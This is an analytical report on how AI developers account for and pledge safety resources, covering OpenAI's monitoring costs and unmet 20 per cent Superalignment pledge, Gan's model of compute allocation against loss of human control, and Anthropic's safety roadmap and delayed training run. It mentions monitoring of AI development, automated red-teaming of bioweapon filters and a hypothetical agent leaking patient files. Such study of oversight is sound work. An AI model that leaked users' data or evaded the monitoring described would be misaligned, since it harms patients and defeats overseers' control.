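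The monitoring system's overhead varies a lot between jobs, and the system covers only some of them. When OpenAI announced the system, it required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a newer model that it suspected had critical hacking ability, it required monitoring of all inference with tools. Fortune (2026) described the overhead as a 20 per cent burden on "aspects of training", which readers could mistake for a fifth of all training compute.

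OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that level of spending, the system would cost about $1 billion a year if a tenth of the money went on monitored inference, and about $5 billion if half did. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill its customers for the extra compute, so the company bears this cost.

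Even $5 billion spent on monitoring would not be a research budget, because monitoring catches models that misbehave, and finding out why they do takes other people and experiments. The cost also depends on how much work the monitoring covers, so it rises when OpenAI trains more models. If engineers built a detector that caught just as much with half the compute, the cost would halve, and a reader who took it for a safety budget would think OpenAI had cut back on safety.

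The figure also omits the cost of delay. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher estimate is 0.03 per cent of $50 billion.

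On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of a security effort that began in early April, and most of the teams involved had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

If all 150 had stayed for three months, they would have contributed about 38 engineer-years of work. Anthropic doesn't say how long each transfer lasted or how many of the engineers worked on each of the three subjects. Customers would also demand reliability, which means keeping the service running, from a company that sold accounting software. The transfer did not go toward research into safer models, although Anthropic also moved an unstated number of researchers from training to safeguards and security.

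The disclosure is still useful because Anthropic also said that its product teams paused most new features. A yearly budget could show the engineers' salaries, but it probably wouldn't list the features that customers didn't get.

### Accounting rules that developers could borrow

No accounting standard settles these questions for safety budgets. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the closest precedent, but it addresses a different problem. Some laws place duties on a developer only if the cost or compute behind a model passes a threshold, so developers have a reason to report low figures.

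Their first rule is to count everything a project used, including failed training runs and discarded versions. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned.

A developer could use the same omission to shrink its reported total and so inflate the share spent on safety. If the hypothetical developer left $2 billion spent on failed runs and discarded models out of its research and development figure, its narrow share would rise from 3.3 to 5 per cent.

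Another of their rules lets a developer leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety work. Their examples include filtering images of child abuse out of training data and teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. To claim the exemption, the developer would have to give an auditable justification of why the work doesn't also make the model more capable.

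That requirement would suit safety budgets well, because a developer that wants to report a large safety budget has the same incentive to call its work "safety" as one that wants to stay below a threshold. Under this rule, the hypothetical developer would have to split its $400 million training budget. It could not count teaching the model to follow ordinary instructions as safety work, though teaching it to refuse harmful requests might qualify.

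A strict rule would also exclude valuable safety work that happens to improve the product, such as Anthropic's repaired environments. A developer could avoid this by publishing separate totals for work that only reduces risk, work with mixed purposes, and everything else. Readers could then apply their own definition of safety work.

Casper and colleagues also recommend itemised reports that an auditor can check, and they allow estimates if the developer explains them. They want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, generating data with a model instead of paying people to write it saves money but takes a lot of compute. A safety budget should give both figures for the same reason. It would also need a rule for counting staff, since Casper and colleagues leave human labour out of their definition of development.

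A more drastic proposal would have every AI company publish its audited compute spending each day, split between training and inference. Rivals and the public could then notice a sudden jump in training. A day's compute would also be easier to agree on than a model's risk. But a company could disguise research as product work, so the proposal relies on heavy penalties for executives who lie. Daily totals wouldn't reveal a safety budget unless they listed safety separately, and someone would still have to decide which jobs counted as safety.

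### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2023 and 2024 a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is still the best-known proposal for how large a safety budget should be.

For the invented developer, a third of research and development would be $2 billion. To reach that, it would have to increase its safety spending tenfold under the narrow definition, but less than double it under the broad definition with monitoring and moderation removed. The phrase "ethical use" fits the broader definition better. Anthropic's 6 per cent can't be compared directly with the third, because it covers only compute and the call concerns whole budgets.

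In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed tentative rules for American developers, meant to control when AI systems above a given level of ability arrive. According to Gan's summary, the rules would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. They would also limit which models a company could use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

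The minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers work better together than either would alone. If the rules protected only one, a company short of compute could take chips from the other and leave capability research untouched. With both in place, it has to cut capability research. Requiring the safety research to be transparent also helps, because outsiders who can read it are harder to mislead about its purpose.

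IFP, an American think tank, proposes a more conditional approach, in which regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. They would encourage a company to move compute and staff to serving customers, or to making further automation safer, only if it crossed a threshold. This would avoid burdening companies before the danger appears, provided the regulators set the threshold in the right place.

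### Gan's model of where the compute comes from

Setting a minimum share of compute for safety doesn't determine where that compute should come from. Gan uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research.

The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top experts in general. At the start, one company gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Catastrophe in the model means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

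Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger by a factor of e^(−S). If the share of compute for safety is s, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5%)]

At the starting safety share of 5 per cent, half of the company's learning comes from studying the models it already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute, so extra compute brings diminishing returns. Raising the share to 14.8 per cent nearly triples that compute but speeds up learning by only 36 per cent. Even so, by month 18 the extra knowledge makes the danger about 43 per cent lower than it would have been.

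A regulator chooses how to divide the compute. In the main case, customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may arrive more than a year late. If the regulator takes all the extra compute for safety research from customers at a constant rate, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent, the safety share rises to 14.8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

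Better timing brings it down to 51 per cent. The company starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety, then returns to 5 per cent halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and customers lose less at the start, when the company has less compute and its models are worse.

If the starting probability is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting probability is 75 per cent and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25 per cent. The model takes the starting probability as given and calculates only how much the safety research reduces it.

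The size of the cut also depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan sets this productivity to match a judgement from the AI Futures Project that a cautious approach would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning. If safety research is less productive than that, the benefit can almost disappear. In one variation, safety research is weak, its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and it also speeds up capability research. The regulator's chosen division of compute then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent.

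Taking the compute from capability research instead slows progress. Safety researchers then have more time before each dangerous level, but the company also spends longer at each level, which adds some risk. Customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the 18 months of progress are complete.

The best source of compute for extra safety research depends mostly on how much of the freed compute customers could use. If they could use 95 per cent of the company's compute afterwards, the extra compute should come from the customers' share. If they could never use more than 45 per cent, some should also come from capability research. The threshold between these two cases is 63.5 per cent.

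Which option is cheaper also depends on the company's starting point. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute, slowing it is cheaper, however much compute customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's S-1 that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. He concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 per cent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

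Gan assumes that the regulator can see what every chip is doing and can enforce the division. He acknowledges that telling safety research from capability research is harder than telling training from inference. A regulator who tried to apply his results would therefore have the same trouble telling the two kinds of research apart as the reader of the invented accounts.

### Checking inputs before results arrive

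Many people would object to any fixed share because it measures what a company puts in, not how much risk it removes. A company could meet the target by relabelling work, as the invented developer did when it went from 2 to 6 per cent, or by wasting money. A one-line change that stopped the agent from uploading files would add almost nothing to the safety budget, while a failed six-month project would add a great deal.

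The case for measuring inputs is that they can be checked sooner than results. For a rare catastrophe, results may arrive only when it happens. A regulator could check in the first month whether a company had assigned the chips and people it promised. Casper and colleagues cite the argument that cost and compute can be measured early and verified by outsiders.

That point, however, concerns the total compute behind a model, which is easier to verify than the share spent on safety. An outsider could confirm that a company used a million GPU-hours without being able to tell whether 50,000 of them went to safety. Simple counts of other things don't solve this problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), for example, compares companies by how much they publish, which leaves out unpublished work.

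Gan's model gives another reason to care about labels. He considers a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. With full use of the freed compute, the worst result is 5.9 percentage points more risk than a fully informed regulator would have accepted. That whole gap would disappear if the regulator knew whether safety work also speeds up capability research, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. Dual-purpose work delays customers less, so a regulator who knew about it could require more safety.

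Relabelling is less of a problem when a developer publishes individual items and keeps the same definitions from year to year. If the invented developer reduced its spending on pure safety research from $150 million to $60 million, it couldn't hide the cut by adding content moderation to the total. Comparisons between companies would still be much less reliable, because two companies can define the same item differently.

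Inputs and results are also useful at different times. In the first month of repairing the leaking agent, the rate of leaks has not had time to change, so the number of engineers assigned to the repair may be the only evidence that the developer has started. Later, a hospital would learn more from the monthly rate of leaks than from any budget.

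## OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team leading this research, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received the compute. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise, which was worded so loosely that both accounts could be true.

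### The promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. At the time, developers aligned their models largely by having people judge the answers, which stops working once people can't follow what a model is doing. The team gave itself four years to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

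For this, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Later that month, Filan (2023) asked Leike in *24*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, why OpenAI had chosen 20 per cent and not 5 or 80. Leike said that the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger one might have left too little compute for training leading models. He thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

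He also said that "secured to date" meant the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. The team had about 20 people and was still working out how to use so much compute. He said the team might need much less or have to ask for more.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

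Leike gave his reasons publicly. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CNN, 2024). He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, according to Fortune (2024). Leike ran the team, so this is good evidence that it was short of compute. But in the posts that CNN and Fortune quote, he gave no figure and didn't mention the 20 per cent.

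A few days later, anonymous sources claimed that OpenAI had broken its promise. Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All of them said that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

According to these sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

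The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the quarrel over Altman can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

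The sources had good reason to stay anonymous. They feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Members of the team would have known how much compute they received, but not necessarily how much other teams used for related research, which became important when OpenAI gave its side.

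OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the team's compute.

### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman with twelve questions and asked for answers by 13 August. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They wanted it to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it didn't plan to, to state the percentage it was actually dedicating.

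This meant OpenAI could answer "yes" without giving a percentage. In restating the pledge, the senators also left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July that OpenAI would keep its promise to put 20 per cent of its computing resources towards safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. He added that the company had always intended the compute for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. He did not say how much of it OpenAI had used.

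Altman made the same point in a post on X, which LatestLY reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the ...". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* misreported this minimum as a maximum of "up to 20%".

### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific number in a New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the Superalignment team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

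Tech Brew doesn't say who supplied the figure or what it is a percentage of. It could be a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, or of all the compute the company was using when the team was active. The investigation also drew on internal memos, but Tech Brew doesn't link the compute figure to them.

The age of the team's hardware could make its share of computing power smaller than its share of chips. A team with 2 per cent of OpenAI's chips, each doing a third as much work per hour as the others, would have had about 0.7 per cent of the computing power.

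### Four readings of one sentence

One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. It was also unclear whether the promise covered chips that OpenAI bought later. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

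Suppose OpenAI's total compute is 1 unit in the first year, then 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three years, for a total of 40. This growth rate is realistic, since OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 40 units |
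|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first-year chips, held for four years | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 5% of the first-year chips each year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the first-year chips for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, alignment research gets forty times as much compute as under the least generous ones. Someone who heard "20 per cent of OpenAI's compute" would expect 8 units. The words "secured to date" fit 0.8 units much better, since they refer to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, once better chips are included. If it grew at that rate throughout the four years, those 0.8 units would be less than 1 per cent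 of the total.

Leike counted chips on order as secured, which raises the amount somewhat. If OpenAI had already ordered another 2 units of yearly capacity, to arrive at the start of the second year, a fifth of the secured compute would be 0.2 units in the first year and 0.6 in each later year. That adds up to 2 units, or 5 per cent of the total.

A pledge of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute and a pledge of a fifth of its first-year chips would both require 20 per cent of its compute in the first year. The Superalignment team lasted only ten months, so whether the pledge covered future chips has little bearing on whether the team got its share. If the team received 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute in that time, it got a tenth or less of what either reading required, and less than half of what 5 per cent a year would have given it.

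Only the back-loaded plan is consistent with so little compute. OpenAI's announcement doesn't rule that plan out, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI could still keep its promise. It would be a strange way to run the project, though. Leike told Filan he wanted the automated researcher mostly finished after three years, and a plan that delivered most of the compute in the fourth year would have been little use for building it.

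The New Yorker's figure also happens to match the 2 per cent in the table's last column, but this doesn't mean that the team got what OpenAI had promised. The 2 per cent is a four-year average, and it is low only because OpenAI's total compute grows so much after the first year.

### One team or the whole company

Kwon and Altman had a point about the Superalignment team, because OpenAI never promised it all of the compute. In the subtitle of the 2023 announcement, OpenAI linked the 20 per cent to "this effort", straight after mentioning the new team. But in the body, it pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that it expected many teams to contribute, although the Superalignment team was its main research bet.

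Some readers thought it had. One of them drafted a correction to Altman's post, which is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). According to the correction, the original commitment was specifically to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike. This is closer to the 2023 text than Altman's version, but it leaves out the other teams.

Altman's version, "safety efforts across the entire company", is much broader than the 2023 promise. OpenAI had written that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The 20 per cent was for learning to control far stronger systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI could count the compute it used to stop an agent from leaking files under Altman's wording, but probably not under the original, unless the fix also taught researchers something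 about controlling those future systems.

If OpenAI could count all its work on aligning current models towards the pledge, it might reach 20 per cent without giving superintelligence research any extra compute. Leike told Filan that this work had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. He also said that the main method, training on human feedback, had made models much more valuable commercially. OpenAI would have paid for much of this work without the pledge.

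So Kahn's sources and Kwon could both be right, because the team could have got far less than a fifth while OpenAI was on course to spend a fifth on safety as Kwon defined it. To check Kwon's claim, readers would still need to know how much compute the other teams had used.

### What a testable pledge must state

A stranger with access to OpenAI's compute records should be able to tell whether it has kept its promise. The 2023 wording would have needed seven things to make that possible:

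1. The base, meaning the total that the percentage is a share of. OpenAI should have said whether chips on order counted, whether later purchases did, and how to compare old chips with new ones.
2. The period, with a first and a last day. "Over the next four years" came close, but it was unclear whether the phrase described when OpenAI would spend the compute or when it would acquire it.
3. A minimum for each year, since otherwise a company can put off nearly all the spending until the end.
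4. The recipient. If several teams share the compute, the pledge should say how much the main one is sure to get.
5. A definition of safety work, so that the company can't meet the target by counting work on its products.
6. Who reports, and how often. OpenAI named nobody, and the public learned about the shortage from people who were afraid to give their names.
7. What follows a miss. This could be a penalty that the company imposes on itself, whether or not the law also treats a broken promise as a misleading statement.

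OpenAI could have written its promise like this:

> From 5 July 2023 to 4 July 2027, OpenAI will devote at least 20 per cent of the capacity of the chips it had in use or on order on 5 July 2023 to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It will meet this minimum in each of the four years, counting ordered chips from the day they start running and weighting all chips by speed. At least half of this compute will go to the Superalignment team, or to a team that takes over its work. Improving or testing current products does not count. Every three months an outside auditor will publish the amount due and the amount used, by team. If OpenAI falls short in any year, it will make up the difference within six months, and it will not start a training run larger than any before until it has done so.

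The half, the three months and the six months are only examples. Quarterly reports would have been practical because OpenAI already set its compute budgets every quarter. They would also have been necessary because the team closed within a year, so a yearly report would have come too late to help it. If the team was getting 1 or 2 per cent, the public could have seen that in quarterly reports by the end of 2023. OpenAI would not yet have broken its promise, but Leike would have had a published number to take to his managers.

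A fixed minimum can also lead to waste. In 2023 Leike's team didn't know how to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute well, and he told Filan he didn't want to squander it. Under the rewritten promise, a team in that position might run pointless experiments to reach its target. OpenAI could avoid this by letting the team put off using part of a year's compute, as long as the team itself asked for the delay and the auditor published the request. Readers could then tell a team that wasn't ready to use its chips from one that had asked for them and been refused.

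## Schedules of dated safety goals

A developer that publishes a safety schedule promises results by certain dates, usually without saying what resources they will take. In its 2023 pledge, OpenAI instead promised an amount of compute and left most of the timing open. Anthropic has kept a safety schedule, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, since February 2026. By 24 November, Anthropic had logged twelve updates to it, five of them on one day in October.

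Many of the goals need people from several departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that a public deadline will be a "forcing function" that gets them to do it. It also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals, and thinks policymakers and customers should know where safety practices are heading. It doesn't mention people who could be harmed without being customers, such as a patient whose file an AI agent leaks.

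### The policy behind the roadmap

Anthropic introduced the roadmap when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version of that policy, from September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they were and committed Anthropic not to release one until the safeguards for its level were ready. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the third level of protection in May 2025, after testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

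Version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite", took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced the roadmap and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Instead of setting fixed safeguards for each level, Anthropic now aims to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, though thezvi points out that Anthropic also decides whether the argument is strong.

Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped the promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. thezvi reads the new policy as promising to put safety first only when Anthropic has a significant lead. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it.

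Roadmap goals put less pressure on Anthropic to finish safety work on time than its old policy did. Anthropic says the old policy worked as a forcing function, and gives the third-level protections as its example. Under that policy, a late safeguard could delay a model that the whole company wanted to release. If a roadmap goal is late, Anthropic can still release its models, and the main penalty is having to disclose the delay publicly.

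### What happened to each goal

The table follows each goal from its first target date. By 2 April, Anthropic had also met an earlier goal of choosing and starting two ambitious security projects, which it calls "moonshots".

| Goal | First target | Change | Anthropic's reason | Result by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security moonshots, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | Other security work would reduce risk more | "Broadly achieved" (19 October) |
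| Data retention | Decision on a new goal by 10 May 2026 | No new goal | Other internal processes would drive the work | Report finished 29 March; goal removed 5 May |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | – | Counted as met (8 July) |
| Training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July; retired 19 October | Rethinking which alignment goals work best | Partly done; no dated successor |
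| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | – | Met early (19 October) |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | – | Open |
| Close monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | – | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added 19 October | Anthropic is building more of its own data centres | Open |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New on 19 October | – | Open |
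| Policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | New on 19 October | – | Open |

The two moonshot projects are meant to protect Anthropic against the best-resourced attackers in the world. In one, engineers tried out what daily work would be like on networks cut off from the outside. In the other, they built a way to check that a model's answers come from the right weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

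On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it. It said the staff would reduce risk more by working on the broad security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

On 19 October, nineteen days after the new deadline, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the isolated-network project. It had built prototypes to learn how much such a network would slow people down, but had not focused on the physical security the network would need. It also judged the other project achieved, and renamed it from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could do the job. Outsiders can't tell whether the new name reflects a better idea or whether Anthropic made the target easier.

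Red-teaming a safeguard means attacking it yourself to find gaps. Anthropic already paid outsiders to do this through a bug bounty, and it wanted an automated method that would outperform all of them together. It tested its new system on three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, using eight questions from the bounty. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks to months.

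Anthropic met this goal about ten weeks early. The result is easier to assess than the others because it comes with a human benchmark and a score. However, the comparison covers only biological weapons, while the goal was to red-team Anthropic's systems in general. Beating the best entry on each question is also different from beating everyone's findings combined. Anthropic judges that it did both and says it will publish more detail.

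**Alignment.** This goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against the constitution. It checked a sample, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It also tested its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but less extensively than planned.

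Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. Dropping the date for alignment as a whole is harder to defend than dropping a check that finds nothing new, which may well be sensible. Anthropic says it must improve "quickly and dramatically" in four areas, and alignment is now the only one without a dated goal of its own.

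Anthropic had already loosened part of this goal in July, in an entry it described as a clarification. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, it would have to publish the revision by 1 April under the old wording and by 30 August under the new. Anthropic may always have meant the later date, but readers of the first version would have expected the earlier one.

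**Data retention and policy.** After finishing an internal report on how long to keep user data for safety purposes, Anthropic gave itself six weeks to set another goal or announce that it wouldn't. It announced within the six weeks that it wouldn't, because it had begun a major project on the subject and didn't think a public date would speed it up. A date may not have made Anthropic's staff work faster, but it would have let outsiders know when to expect the result.

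The two new policy goals are easy to check because each requires a publication by a set date. They are also easy to meet. For the framework on pace, Anthropic promises to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, and either would meet the goal.

The roadmap had seven dated goals in May, six of them for technical work. After the October changes it had five, of which three are for technical work and two are policy papers. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic removes goals it has met. But Anthropic also says it will set new goals whenever it meets old ones, and it hasn't replaced the red-teaming goal with a dated one.

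Anthropic chose all these goals and graded its own results. It disclosed the gap in physical security and the limited tests on misbehaving models, but readers know about those gaps only because Anthropic chose to mention them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of the company's safety reports in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators could grade the results instead if Anthropic let them see the unredacted goals.

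### OpenAI's 120 days

OpenAI published a much shorter schedule in September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It covered 120 days of planned work, ending on 31 December, on how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress. The firmest date was for parental controls, which OpenAI promised within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if ChatGPT detected that the teenager was in acute distress. OpenAI also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, and to make it easier for users to reach emergency services and people they trust.

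The parental controls arrived on 29 September, within the month. In late October OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent, by its own measurement. The company did not launch a way for adults to name a trusted contact within the 120 days. It had said only that it would try to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year, so it did not break a promise.

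Visible features are the easiest safety goals for outsiders to verify. Any parent with a ChatGPT account could check in October whether the controls existed, but almost nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its isolated network works. A parent who finds the controls still doesn't know whether distress notices arrive when they should.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the start moved from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about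 one, had prompted the delay.

Unlike the changes in the roadmap's log, this one delayed a more capable model to give safety work time to catch up. Amodei (2026) had argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

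A six-week delay is a real disadvantage if US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. It is also some evidence against thezvi's reading of the S-1, that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. But the disadvantage comes later. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November, and smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, but it postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards.

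Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and the company alone decides whether it is satisfied.

A little outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new model. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and reasons that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus doesn't establish how long the delay was meant to be or what has to happen before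 it ends.

Anthropic could have answered much of this objection with its own roadmap. Two of the open goals, on attack investigations and internal monitoring, are due on 1 January 2027, the month training is supposed to start. If Anthropic had promised not to start training until it had met both, it would have published a condition for ending the delay, and missing a safety goal would again have held up the company's work.

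### Safety dates and capability dates

The developer of the leaking agent might promise a fix by 1 July. If it plans to start selling the agent to hospitals in April, patients would be exposed for up to three months. Readers need to know both when a fix is due and when the danger begins to judge whether the fix is early enough.

Anthropic publishes both a capability forecast and dated safety goals, and their dates don't fully match. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By then it expects to have met most of its goals and to be carrying out systematic alignment audits, though it has retired the dated goal that covered the audits. But the broad security improvements aren't due until 1 July 2027. If such a model arrived that early, Anthropic could hold it for several months, with many governments wanting to steal it, before finishing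 the work meant to protect it.

When models improve faster, a safety deadline becomes less adequate even if the date doesn't change. METR, which spent several weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. The October update came about eight and a half months before the July 2027 security deadline. At double the pace, models would improve as much in that time as they would have in about 17 months at the old pace. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Tech Trenches, which would be equivalent to 11 to 25 months at the old pace.

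OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The OpenAI safety documents described in earlier sections contain no comparable list of dated safety goals. OpenAI did once have such a goal. In 2023, its Superalignment team set out to solve the alignment of much smarter systems by July 2027, eight months before the current target for the automated researcher. A developer that publishes only a capability date tells investors and the public when to expect the product and its risks, but not what safety work will be ready by then.

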